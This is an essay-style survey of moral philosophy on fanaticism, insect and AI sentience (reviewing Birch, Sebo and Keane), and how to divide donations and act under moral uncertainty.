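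Wilkinson's best-known objection is that, if value has a ceiling, we might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing a charity, although nothing we do can affect them. This is because the importance of what we do now would depend on how close the universe already is to the ceiling. Cowen (2001) similarly objects in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* that if we discovered enough people on other planets, everyone on Earth would be worth almost nothing. Wilkinson adds that opponents of fanaticism must often choose one option while knowing that they would choose the other if they learned more, whatever they learned.

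Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reply that how much risk is worth taking can reasonably depend on how much is at stake. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, since refusing to gamble with a billion lives seems sensible even for someone who would gamble with one. It helps less with the Egypt objection. An online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper notes that his version of that objection assumes outcomes are better when they contain more total value, so people who also care about equality, for example, can resist it. They already think that how good an outcome is depends partly on how people they can't affect are doing. But giving the Egyptians' lives some relevance is different from letting them determine whether saving a life today is worth the trouble.

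Fanaticism also has serious problems. Suppose a ticket offers a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the ticket's expected value, which is therefore infinite, so someone who maximises expected value prefers the ticket to any prize she could win. If she scratches the ticket, she will want to trade whatever she wins for another unscratched ticket, even though the first was just as good before she scratched it. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory has similar problems, even if it doesn't use expected value.

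Fanatics also tend to become obsessed with infinity. Suppose our descendants were nearly certain that no one can ever achieve infinite value. They could build a magnificent but finite utopia, or spend almost everything on research into infinite value. A fanatical society would probably choose the research and continue it for as long as any doubt remained.

Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences, but he has not shown that the consequences of accepting it are less implausible. Beckstead and Thomas call the problem a paradox and leave it unsolved, which seems the better judgment.

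Being unsure which moral theory is true doesn't automatically help. If someone weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it and adds up the results, a fanatical theory can dominate the sum even when she thinks it very unlikely. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds that choosing the option with the highest median rating across theories avoids this problem completely, so McLaughlin overstates the point when he says that no account of moral uncertainty escapes it.

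### Values without a common scale

McLaughlin's own solution is to give up the first of Cowen's conditions, and he is more than 60% confident that something like this is right. If welfare and dignity have no common scale, we can sometimes tell which of two outcomes is better, but sometimes neither is better and they aren't equal either. World A is clearly better than world B at first, but as we add happy lives to B, the two become incomparable at some point and may stay that way however many lives we add. Numbers can still matter when other things are roughly equal, as when a donor compares two charities that treat the same disease.

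In 1996 Cowen called this "a surrender, not a solution". He argued that the huge world of dreary lives seems repugnant only because we thought we could compare it with the happy one. The complaint is fair, because most people who recoil from that world want to say that it is worse, and a pluralist of this kind cannot say so once the population is large enough. Pluralism also gives no guidance in the cases where most is at stake. If two options are incomparable, it is presumably permissible to choose either, including the huge world of dreary lives.

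### Principles with a limited range

By 2001 Cowen was himself prepared to restrict the comparisons by fixing a maximum population in advance. He noticed that Parfit first describes the dreary lives and only then picks a population large enough to give them the higher total welfare. One of Cowen's examples compares fifty billion people with an average welfare of 800 to forty trillion at 0.3. The totals are 40 trillion and 12 trillion, so the smaller world is better even on the utilitarian's terms. Every extra happy life still adds its full value, so Cowen avoids the main drawback of a ceiling on value.

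But someone can always ask about a larger world. With 200 trillion people, the dreary total would be 60 trillion, and refusing to consider that world doesn't show that it is worse. Cowen points out that the universe seems to contain a finite amount of matter and energy. That would justify a maximum population, but if Bostrom is right that 10<sup>52</sup> people could live, the maximum may be too high to help. According to McLaughlin, Cowen later told the philosopher William MacAskill that utilitarian reasoning may be only a "mid-scale theory", suited to questions like rent control but not to how one person should live or to the whole of nature. This fits how people use it, though Cowen doesn't say which scales count as the middle.

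*Exceeding Expectations* offers a more principled limit for tiny probabilities: choosing an option is irrational only if another option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. We are very unsure how much value there is in the rest of the universe, and once we add that uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often dominates in ordinary cases. It may not dominate when its advantage depends on a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff, and it is then permissible either to take the long shot or to decline it. Where the line falls depends on our uncertainty about remote parts of the universe, and Wilkinson found a similar dependence on ancient Egypt strange.

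### Getting off without a principle

Someone may want to stop short of an argument's more extreme conclusions without being able to say why she stops at a particular point. McLaughlin borrows a reply from the philosopher Bernard Williams that it can be principled to insist on drawing a line even if no principle determines where to draw it. Moderates can say the same about how many lives must be at stake to justify torture.

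Getting off this way is usually untidy, but it is irrational only if the passenger's other beliefs or choices conflict. If she accepts all four of Cowen's conditions, she contradicts herself, and getting off doesn't fix that. She is consistent if she thinks one of them must be false but doesn't know which. Her critics are no better off, because everyone has to give up something plausible. Cowen concludes that one ugly implication rarely refutes a theory, since its rivals will have ugly implications too. He also distrusts arguments that establish a view by eliminating the alternatives, such as Kagan's case for strong duties to others.

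Her choices must also be consistent. If she accepts each of the devil's trades and then pays to get her first ticket back, she ends up where she started, with less money. If she decides beforehand to stop after a hundred trades, she keeps a 90% chance of 10<sup>100</sup> happy years and avoids this loss. She won't be able to explain why the hundred-and-first trade is worse than the hundredth, and she may miss something good, but these drawbacks are small compared with ending up with the last ticket.

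Alexander was willing to accept Buck's argument that animal welfare is more important than human welfare, and he limited only how much he would do about it. This is consistent as long as he doesn't also claim that doing more would be no better. But his policy doesn't settle how much each circle should get, so someone who sends one dollar abroad and gives the rest to the local museum could claim to be following it. Alexander's endorsement of giving at least a tenth is harder to abuse, because a donor who commits to a figure in advance can't lower it whenever a new group turns out to matter.

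## Do recent books on insect and AI sentience soften their conclusions with good reason?

Three recent authors seem to go further in theory than in what they recommend about insects and artificial intelligence, much as Alexander did about animals. The philosopher Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) is about how to treat beings that may be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jeff Sebo asks in *The Moral Circle* (2025) which beings matter morally and what we owe them. The anthropologist Webb Keane describes in *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025) how different cultures deal with animals, machines and gods.

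Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, review all three books. They think each author leads readers close to a radical conclusion, that humanity deserves far less priority than it gives itself, and then recommends something much milder. They aren't sure this is a mistake. In a preprint of the review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) wrote, "We take no stand on ponens vs. tollens", meaning that they would not say whether to accept the radical conclusion or reject a premise. In the published version, they say, without specifying who holds which view, that one of them is tempted to accept the conclusion and the other would rather change any principle that implies it.

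### The insect calculation

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong start from the claims that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so together they would count for as much as 10<sup>13</sup> humans, over a thousand times the number of people alive.

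Insects may feel nothing at all, but multiplying by the chance that they are sentient changes the result less than one might expect:

| Chance that insects are sentient | Their expected weight, in humans | Compared with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10<sup>13</sup> | 1,250 times as much |
| 10% | 10<sup>12</sup> | 125 times as much |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.25 times as much |

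The figure of a millionth is a guess with some basis in neuron counts. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, a ratio of roughly one to 600,000, although the capacity for pleasure and pain is probably not simply proportional to the number of neurons. If insects are certainly sentient, humanity's total capacity would exceed theirs only if each insect had less than a billionth of a human's.

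However, the two claims imply only how much concern we owe each insect. The conclusion also requires that these tiny amounts add up to something that can outweigh a person, and someone worried about large numbers swamping everything else might reject that premise. The calculation also compares totals, while a decision depends on what we can change. If nobody knows how to improve the life of a wild beetle, the beetles' great total weight gives us no immediate reason to spend money on them.

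The reviewers' argument about AI relies on the capacity for conscious deliberation, not on tiny weights. Many philosophers think that any being able to deliberate consciously about what to do, at least as well as humans can, deserves at least equal rights. If AI systems soon have this ability, they will deserve those rights too. This makes it harder to dismiss insects on the grounds that human minds are more sophisticated, because an AI system with a still more sophisticated mind might then outrank humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that humans are just above the one threshold that matters and that there isn't a higher one.

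One could reply that everyone above the threshold has equal status, just as people have equal rights whatever their intelligence. This is consistent, and it protects individual humans from being outranked. But it also grants equal rights to any AI systems above the threshold, and these could far outnumber us.

### Suspicious convergence

In 2016 the physician Gregory Lewis illustrated what he called suspicious convergence with a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend says that she cares more about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is the best way to promote that too. He might be right, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, and it is more likely that he wanted to support the opera all along.

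The same suspicion applies to an author who argues that insects may matter enormously but then recommends roughly what people would have done anyway. Suppose a government has ten serious options, and knowing which is best for humans tells us nothing about which is best once insects count. Then the chance that the same option is best on both views is only one in ten.

Sometimes there is a good reason for moderation. For example, ending factory farming would spare animals and reduce the risk of new diseases in humans, so people with very different values could favour it. To test a reason for moderation, we can ask whether the author would still accept it in a case where it led away from common sense.

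### Birch's panels

Birch's basic principle is that we ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings. Suffering is gratuitous if it comes from an indefensible activity, such as torturing an animal for fun, or if people did not take proportionate steps to prevent it. He applies this to "sentience candidates", beings that have a realistic possibility of sentience and for which there is enough evidence to design precautions. He counts all adult insects among them.

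To decide what is proportionate, he would convene panels of at least 150 randomly selected citizens. Experts would inform them, and they would ask four questions about each proposed measure:

1. Is it permissible in principle? A measure that violates an absolute human right, such as the right not to be enslaved, is not.
2. Is it adequate? It must bring the risk down to an acceptable level, or as low as any permissible option can.
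3. Is it reasonably necessary? It must not impose costs beyond those needed to make it adequate.
4. Is it consistent with how we treat other risks?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect human panels to protect human interests. They ask why no ordinary panel would think it proportionate to raze London to prevent all the animal deaths there. If a species' seats depended on its numbers, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every human one, based on the second row of the table. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a philosopher much like Birch who keeps Birch's principles, sees that human panels would violate them, and recommends something far more radical.

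This imaginary philosopher has added to Birch's principles the claim that concern must be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain. Birch argues against using any common currency of welfare to set policy, because nobody knows how to compare a dog's well-being with a person's, and because a currency would impose a utilitarian judgment on people who reasonably reject it. Assigning seats by multiplying numbers, likelihood and degree of sentience would use such a currency. Razing London with people in it would also fail Birch's first test.

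He also differs from the reviewers in aiming for policies that people with conflicting moral views can accept as legitimate. The words "at minimum" make his principle a weakening, so one can accept it and still believe that insects matter more in total than humans. He doesn't think panels determine what is right. If a panel decided that people may torture octopuses without limit, he would accept this as public policy but not in his private life.

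The use of panels therefore follows from his views about democracy, but some of the moderate results he expects from them do not follow from his tests. He predicts that panels would not find bans on driving or pesticides "reasonably necessary". But by his own definition, that test only rules out burdens beyond what is needed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the acceptable level of insect suffering is low, a ban on pesticides might be necessary. A panel would probably reject the ban because its members care much more about cheap food than about insects, which is the attitude in dispute.

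Birch makes a similar move when he rejects the rule that we should reduce animal suffering "as much as reasonably possible". He points out that people could reasonably stop driving or adopt the strict non-violence of Jainism, but there is no consensus that they ought to. This lack of agreement is a good reason to leave the rule out of a framework built on consensus, but it isn't evidence that the rule is false. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) reports John Adenitire's objection that seeking reforms acceptable to every reasonable view risks giving defenders of the status quo a veto.

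An appeal to caution doesn't determine how far to go either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that caution will lead someone who most fears hurting fish to ban a kind of fishing that might cause them pain, but will lead someone who most fears harming the people whose livelihoods depend on it to wait for better evidence. Birch told 80,000 Hours that "err on the side of caution" is too vague by itself, since it could describe anything from a tiny gesture to a dramatic change in how we live. He uses proportionality to make it more definite, but what counts as proportionate depends on the panel's values.

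Even so, his specific proposals go beyond common sense. Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming, stop cooks from boiling crabs and lobsters alive without stunning them, and require a licence for insect farms. His fourth test could lead further, since it requires evidence rather than prejudice to justify giving vertebrates more protection than invertebrates. For example, a panel that would forbid farmers to poison birds to protect a crop would have to explain why it allowed them to poison bees.

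Some philosophers would reject even these proposals. Birch quotes Peter Carruthers, who treats it as a "fixed point" that invertebrates make no direct moral claims on us, although he thinks they have desires that we can frustrate. Carruthers recognizes that it would be odd if having a backbone made all the difference, so he also doubts that we have direct duties to nonhuman vertebrates, including apes. This modus tollens response shows how much one may have to give up to avoid duties to insects. Birch instead takes the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering as his fixed point.

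### The rebugnant conclusion

Sebo comes closer to accepting the insect calculation. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) argued that we should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) extended Parfit's population comparison to insects. The comparison starts with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. Each step doubles the number of people and takes one unit from each, until everyone has just one unit, as in Parfit's larger world.

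The large population could also consist of ants. If we had to choose between creating a population of humans and a population of ants, and the ants would have more total pleasure, classical utilitarianism implies that we should create the ants, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion. He assumes utilitarianism for simplicity and doesn't rule out other theories.

He thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory. It seems implausible, but self-interest, prejudice in favour of our own species, attachment to the status quo and insensitivity to large numbers would make it seem implausible even if it were true. This is a reason to give its apparent implausibility less weight, as Huemer advises, but it doesn't support the conclusion itself.

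In practice, Sebo expects utilitarians to have reasons for keeping humans around. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong summarise them, it may be hard to ensure that insects have more pleasure than pain, since so many die young, and humans may be needed to look after them. Microbes raise a similar problem because, although they are very unlikely to feel anything, there are so many of them that their expected welfare might still exceed ours. Sebo replies that if humans survive long enough to settle the galaxy, they could create many more microbes, or other happy beings, than if they made way for microbes now.

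These reasons do follow from utilitarianism if the facts are as Sebo supposes. They also do fairly well on Lewis's test, because he follows them even where they lead away from common sense. He expects the best future population to consist of either far more beings that are much smaller or far fewer that are much larger, such as huge AI systems. Sebo admits that "what saves utilitarians from one surprising conclusion might be another surprising conclusion", since the argument depends on giving the distant future more weight than the present.

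But the argument only supports keeping humans as caretakers. It doesn't justify caretakers who spend nearly everything on themselves.

### Relationships, shared benefits and delay

*The Moral Circle* doesn't assume utilitarianism. In it, Sebo argues that we should give some consideration to any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering. The last row of the table shows how far this could extend moral consideration. Yet he also says that we might have a right to prioritise humanity "for now". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong examine his reasons.

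One is that we may favour those we have close bonds with, those we can best help and those we have harmed. People already use such reasons among themselves, so he hasn't invented them to keep insects out. But these reasons don't always favour humans. In one of the reviewers' examples, a runaway trolley will hit either a stranger from another country or two ants. If the ants live in your garden, you may have a closer relationship with them than with the stranger. The duty to make up for past harm also favours the animals we have farmed and poisoned.

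Sebo also doesn't say how much extra weight relationships can justify. Suppose we give human interests 200 times their impartial weight, as Scheffler's donor did with her own. If insects are certainly sentient and each has a millionth of our capacity, their interests still outweigh ours by about six to one. If there is only a 10% chance that they are sentient, our interests outweigh theirs. So relationships might justify putting humans first, but only on some estimates.

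Sebo also recommends measures that would be good for people and for other beings alike. Two of them are an end to factory farming and a slower, more careful approach to building AI. Anyone who cares about both groups should welcome these policies, but they don't settle whose interests should take priority when the two groups' interests conflict. In those cases, he says we should make at least some sacrifices "while still meeting our own needs".

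Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why we should take meeting our own needs for granted if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. They compare doing so to advising a murderous slave owner to lynch and beat his slaves slightly less often. They also complain that Sebo's book never says whether to save a human stranger or ten million ants. The slavery comparison would be fair if Sebo were sure that insects matter this much, but he claims only that they might. His uncertainty is a reason to do less than certainty would require, but it doesn't explain why human needs should come first no matter how likely it is that insects matter this much.

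His remaining reason is that humanity is at an early stage of its development, so we may put ourselves first to some extent because we need to educate ourselves and become better able to help others. If we can one day devote most of our resources to nonhumans sustainably, we might have a duty to do so. McMahan also postponed ending predation, but he was waiting until we understood the effects of intervening, and ecologists could tell us when we did. It is much harder to tell when humanity is ready to be generous, and people who benefit from waiting can always say that they need more time.

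Accepting this reason would also commit us to doing a lot now. It justifies spending on schools, research and whatever else makes us better able to help later, but not most of what well-off people spend on themselves, so anyone who cites it to defend ordinary life is applying it selectively.

Sebo compared the two books before the review appeared, so he wasn't replying to it, but his comparison explains some of his restraint. He says his book is more radical than Birch's about which beings merit consideration, "though still moderate relative to my own views". He favours gradual reforms that can last and lead to further reforms, and suggests that it helps to have some authors describe long-term goals and others the next steps. Part of the softening therefore concerns what people can be persuaded to do. Whether authors should be franker about that is a separate question. Sebo also thinks we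 must eventually end industrial animal agriculture, so his position still departs from common sense.

### Keane's cultures

Keane starts from the idea that people have long had customs for dealing with beings that are nearly human or more than human, and are now extending these customs to machines. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report his example of an entrepreneur who declared the language model GPT-3 a god and himself its prophet. People in other traditions might see an AI system as a perfect servant or as a self that can be reincarnated. Keane welcomes this variety. He holds that cultures do and should differ in where they draw the lines between animals, humans, machines and gods.

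The reviewers think worship of AI systems could have radical results, because worshippers might put the systems' interests above human ones. Keane neither praises nor condemns such changes. He recommends no particular action and ends by warning about reformers whose good intentions go wrong.

Keane's restraint partly follows from his relativism. If there is no standard outside a culture's way of life, outsiders have little basis for telling its members to change. But reformers often belong to the culture they want to change, as American abolitionists did, and Keane himself says that "no way of life stays still". Relativism gives no reason to side with a culture's traditions against its own critics. Keane would need another reason for his warning, such as evidence that reformers usually do more harm than good.

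Relativism is also a doubtful principle here. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that we should ask whether a cow, an insect or an AI system can really feel pain, not just whether a culture does well by treating it a certain way. A culture might thrive by its own standards and still be terrible for its animals.

### How likely is the whole package?

The radical conclusion depends on several claims being true together. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong list four that Sebo treats as having a real chance of being correct: insects and AI systems matter for their own sake, all beings that matter have an equal stake in life, value adds up across individuals, and equal interests count equally across species and time. They note that each claim might have a real chance of being correct even if the combination does not.

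If each of the four claims has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 0.8%. That is well above the one in a thousand that Sebo considers enough for a being to deserve some consideration. If each has a 15% chance, the combined chance is about 0.05%, which is below that threshold. By Sebo's standard, a reader can therefore think the radical conclusion very unlikely and still have to give it some consideration, although that requires much less than reorganising the world around it.

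Ignorance is probably the best reason for moderation in the near term. We don't know whether insects feel anything, whether their lives are good or bad on balance, or what most of our interventions would do to them. This reason doesn't depend on loyalty to humans, and it would apply equally to a plan that fit common sense. Anyone who holds back because of ignorance should want to reduce it, so we can check whether they support more research, and both authors do. Birch would make companies that want to farm insects pay for the studies needed to write welfare standards before they could sell their products.

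## How should one act while unsure whether the radical view is right?

Someone who takes Singer's argument or the insect calculation seriously, but isn't convinced, still has to decide what to do. Philosophers call this the problem of moral uncertainty. A person can be unsure what to have for dinner because she doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong, just as she can be unsure what to wear because she doesn't know whether it will rain.

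### Moderate policies without moderate theories

The right policy under uncertainty can be moderate even if every moderate theory is false. A well-known puzzle about factual uncertainty shows how. A mine is flooding, and all hundred miners are in one of two shafts, but you have no idea which. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one saves no one, and blocking neither saves ninety. Blocking a shaft at random saves fifty on average, so you should block neither, even though you know this isn't the best act available.

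In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant adapt the puzzle to moral doubt. Ten giraffes are in one shaft and twenty canaries are in the other. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. You know these facts, but you are evenly split between the view that all animals count equally and the view that a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe.

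| Action | Value if all count equally | Value if a canary counts for a quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |

Blocking neither shaft is second best on both views, but it has the best average across them. You can choose it without accepting a third view on which canaries have an intermediate value.

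### Two ways to divide a donation

The last column of the table gives each option's expected choiceworthiness. To calculate it, you multiply the strength of the reasons for the option on each moral theory by your credence in that theory, then add up the results. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend choosing the option with the highest total. The main argument for this is that sensible people already treat uncertainty about facts this way. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, point out that you lock your bicycle even if the chance of theft on any given day is under 5%, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing the bicycle.

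Acting on whichever theory you find most likely is a simple rule, but its result can depend on how finely you divide the theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism. If she divides her 90% evenly among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9% and egoism becomes her favourite theory. Following the rule would then mean doing what she is 90% sure is wrong.

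Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give. She is 90% confident in a human-centred view, on which each dollar given to a health charity does one unit of good and shrimp don't matter. She gives the other 10% of her credence to a shrimp-centred view, on which each dollar spent on shrimp does 1,000 units of good and the health charity's work hardly counts. The expected choiceworthiness of a dollar is then about 0.9 if it goes to the health charity and 100 if it goes to shrimp. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she will give all $1,000 to shrimp, although she is 90% sure this will do no good.

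Stakes this unequal also arise in real decisions. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky estimated that a good health charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages gave hens the equivalent of a year of life for each cent spent. Anyone who values a year of human life ten times as much as a year of hen life would conclude that the campaigns did 1,000 times as much good per dollar.

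Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was explaining why the grantmaker didn't put all its money into its best guess. It practised worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several moral outlooks that one finds credible. He didn't say how large each share should be. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now recommends generally basing the shares on how credible each outlook is, but gives no precise formula. A donor who splits her money exactly in proportion to her credences will give $900 to the health charity and $100 to shrimp.

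### Where the answer comes from

The two methods disagree partly because expected choiceworthiness requires comparing the stakes of different theories, and it is hard to know how. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two views that rank populations, one by average welfare and the other by total welfare. Multiplying every score on the average view by a million leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged but makes that view dominate the calculation. The figure of 1,000 in the shrimp example likewise assumes that a unit of good means the same thing on both views.

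Some philosophers would rescale the theories so that the choice is equally important under each. The result also depends on whether money has diminishing returns. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of good. The best shares are then proportional to credence multiplied by stakes, a ratio of 0.9 to 100 in the original example. The table shows the share shrimp receive when the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness.

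| Returns to spending | Shrimp view's stakes 1,000 times larger | Equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% |
| Logarithmic | 99% | 10% |

Splitting by credence gives shrimp 10% in every case, so it matches expected choiceworthiness only when returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal. Someone who thinks theories have no common scale may think it fair to assume equal stakes. But if much more really is at stake on the shrimp view, splitting by credence leaves out a fact that seems relevant.

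### When hedging favours the extreme theory

Greaves and Ord show that maximising expected choiceworthiness can lead to extreme conclusions even though it gives some weight to every theory. They compare the Total View, which says that an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, with a view on which only the welfare of people who already exist matters.

Suppose the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. Suppose also that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. That makes 10,000 future generations, so the reduction in risk is worth a tenth of one generation's welfare, which is a hundred times the sacrifice. The net gain from making the sacrifice on the Total View is then 99 times the net loss on the other view. Someone with only 2% credence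 in the Total View should therefore make the sacrifice.

For settling other planets, the more speculative figures give a ratio of 100 million to one. As the possible population grows, any credence above zero is eventually enough. However, some theories hold that an additional life makes the world better only if it goes well enough, and someone with high credence in them might end up opposing a very large population of mediocre lives.

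Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good shouldn't determine what anyone does. They think the extinction case is more like insuring a house, because the Total View is a serious theory and an honest enquirer should probably give it, or theories closely related to it, a credence of at least 1%. They also accept that someone might reasonably take their result as a reason to reject the method. The comparison with insurance is persuasive when the sacrifice is 0.1% of one's welfare, but less so for the shrimp donor, since people don't normally spend everything they have on insurance.

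### Chappell's proposal

Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, recommends splitting by credence as part of a broader proposal. He wants to give a principled basis for Scott Alexander's response to the argument about animals, which he describes as opting out of that whole line of abstract reasoning to protect one's sanity.

Chappell first recommends that people form beliefs freely, without feeling obliged to act on them. He would rather his students admit that they fall short and put the matter on a moral to-do list than defend what they already do. They could then notice an improvement that would do a lot of good with little sacrifice. Descartes similarly kept his ethical views and conduct fixed while investigating what he could know for certain. Chappell asks people to prioritise the list sensibly, but if they can always postpone the next item, they have little protection against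 complacency and may never do anything on the list.

He then suggests treating moral outlooks as guides for "subagents", imaginary representatives who each control part of a person's resources. One might look after shrimp, another the long-term future, and another the most reliable ways to help people today. The more credible a person finds an outlook, the more its subagent gets to spend. No single outlook controls all the resources, so one that should have been left out can waste only its own share. Chappell thinks it matters just as much that outlooks most people neglect get something. He argues that if a cause might matter immensely, one would need overwhelming confidence to justify ignoring it.

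He doesn't claim that an ideal agent would do this. Maximising expected choiceworthiness may be right for someone who calculates perfectly, but people make mistakes, and he finds it hard to be confident that any alternative would do better than a split.

However, a split cannot contain every danger. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and all the value in it and a 49% chance of destroying it. He later gambled with his customers' deposits and went to prison. The bet he described is essentially Hurka's button, which raises expected value by 2% with each press but leaves only about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten presses. Nobody can limit this bet to a tenth of the world, because if the subagent who likes it loses, the others lose everything too.

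Chappell therefore treats two kinds of speculative reasoning differently. He welcomes reasoning that gives people more options and protects them against a wider range of moral disasters, such as an argument for helping shrimp. He thinks reasoning that narrows people's options or exposes them to disaster should be discussed in philosophy seminars but not acted on. His examples of this second kind include arguments for double-or-nothing bets with the world at stake, putting people into machines that give them pleasant experiences, stealing to give to charity, and assassination.

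His reason is that people who think they have found a good case for breaking an important norm are usually wrong and can't tell that they are. Suppose they are right one time in ten, and that a mistaken violation does as much harm as a justified one does good. On average, each violation then does net harm equal to 80% of the good done by a justified one. Chappell suggests asking whether breaking the norm would be a legitimate exception by common-sense standards, like lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding.

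He denies that people need to give up consequentialism to avoid violence. Most deontologists now accept that enough good can justify breaking a rule, so they too need a reason not to act violently when they believe the stakes are enormous. The reason he offers is that violence would almost certainly make things worse. So a person can believe that AI might destroy humanity without having any reason to attack the people who build it. This seems right about consequentialists, but he underestimates deontology. A deontologist can require much stronger evidence before breaking a rule, and doesn't need to show that every murder would backfire.

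The test of common sense can also count against acts that are right. In the 1850s, Americans who hid people escaping from slavery broke federal law, and many of their neighbours thought they were wrong. Chappell's distinction helps somewhat, since hiding a fugitive gives that person more options, while the law took options away. But his test would have given a white Southerner the wrong answer. The test is more reliable for someone planning to harm people than for someone planning to disobey people who are doing harm.

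### Whose share, and of what?

Someone who divides resources among outlooks by credibility has to decide what counts as a separate outlook. Chappell would separate them only when a deeper principle is at stake. He suggests three groups: reducing suffering, reliably improving what humanity can do, and backing long shots that might do an enormous amount of good. He isn't sure whether the shares should also reflect stakes, because that might again let one outlook take all the resources. He admits that the shares are partly arbitrary and considers this a real drawback.

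It is also unclear what to divide. The shrimp donor divided $1,000 she had already decided to give away. Someone who is unsure how much to give could divide her whole income. The reader with four credences about what people owe could assign each view a share of her income equal to her credence in it, then give away the fraction of that share that the view requires. She would then give the 27% average calculated earlier, which could be a sensible policy even though she doesn't believe people owe that much.

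Maximizing expected choiceworthiness may require more than splitting resources by credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car but could save a child's life with the money instead. He mostly believes that giving is optional, but he suspects that Singer may be right that it is required. Giving is permissible on both views, and keeping the money may be gravely wrong, so it seems he should give it all, however slight his suspicion. If he instead splits the money in proportion to his credence in each view, he owes only the share for Singer's view and may do as he likes with the rest.

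Diminishing returns might provide a less arbitrary reason to diversify. Karnofsky guessed that in some causes ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten outlooks, one of which is five times as good a bet as each of the others. Giving each an equal share would produce 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving everything to the best one would produce only 5 × 2 = 10. In a comment on Chappell's essay, Vasco Grilo argued that maximising expected choiceworthiness with a realistic model of diminishing returns might be a more principled way to diversify than splitting by credibility. He would also spend more on reducing the uncertainty, such as through research on animal sentience.

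Grilo's approach gives a reason for each share, but it doesn't guarantee a moderate split. In the logarithmic case, 99% goes to shrimp. Karnofsky conceded that diminishing returns probably won't justify diversifying when one outlook seems better by orders of magnitude. The 99% figure also assumes that nobody else funds either cause. When others have already given millions, an extra $1,000 barely changes how much good the next dollar does, so diminishing returns give a small donor almost no reason to split. Another commenter thought this was true of nearly all effective altruists.

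Coefficient Giving mainly relies on a different argument, which is that outlooks may differ on what kind of thing matters, and there may be no common scale on which to compare them. Karnofsky added an argument from fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, a rich person who kept a tenth for her own cause would still achieve half of what she could have achieved for it, and the others would gain a great deal. The argument works best for someone who thinks of her moral doubts as divided sympathies. It is less convincing if one of the views is false, because fairness doesn't require giving money to a cause on the basis of a false view.

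People who agree that diversification is good may disagree about who should diversify. Chappell thinks society should spread its resources, and he allows that a donor might best contribute to this by giving everything to a cause that others neglect. Grilo asked whether this could apply to large funders too, since Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 came to only about 0.001% of the world's output. So a donor with a credence of only 0.1 in the shrimp view might give shrimp all $1,000 to make society's spending more balanced, whereas she would make a moderate gift if she were diversifying only her own budget.

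### Bargains and parliaments

Splitting can also be self-defeating. In the mine, using half the bricks on each shaft would kill all the animals. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe another case, in which Jane is torn between the view that we should create more happy people and the view that creating people is gravely wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. On both views, it would be better to buy bed nets that protect children from malaria, though this is not the best option on either.

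They propose giving each theory an imaginary representative who owns a share of the resources and can make deals. Jane's representatives would agree on bed nets. The shrimp donor's representatives have no deal that benefits both, so they keep the 90–10 split. In the mathematical version, multiplying one theory's scores by 1,000 does not change the outcome, so a theory cannot gain influence merely by assigning higher stakes.

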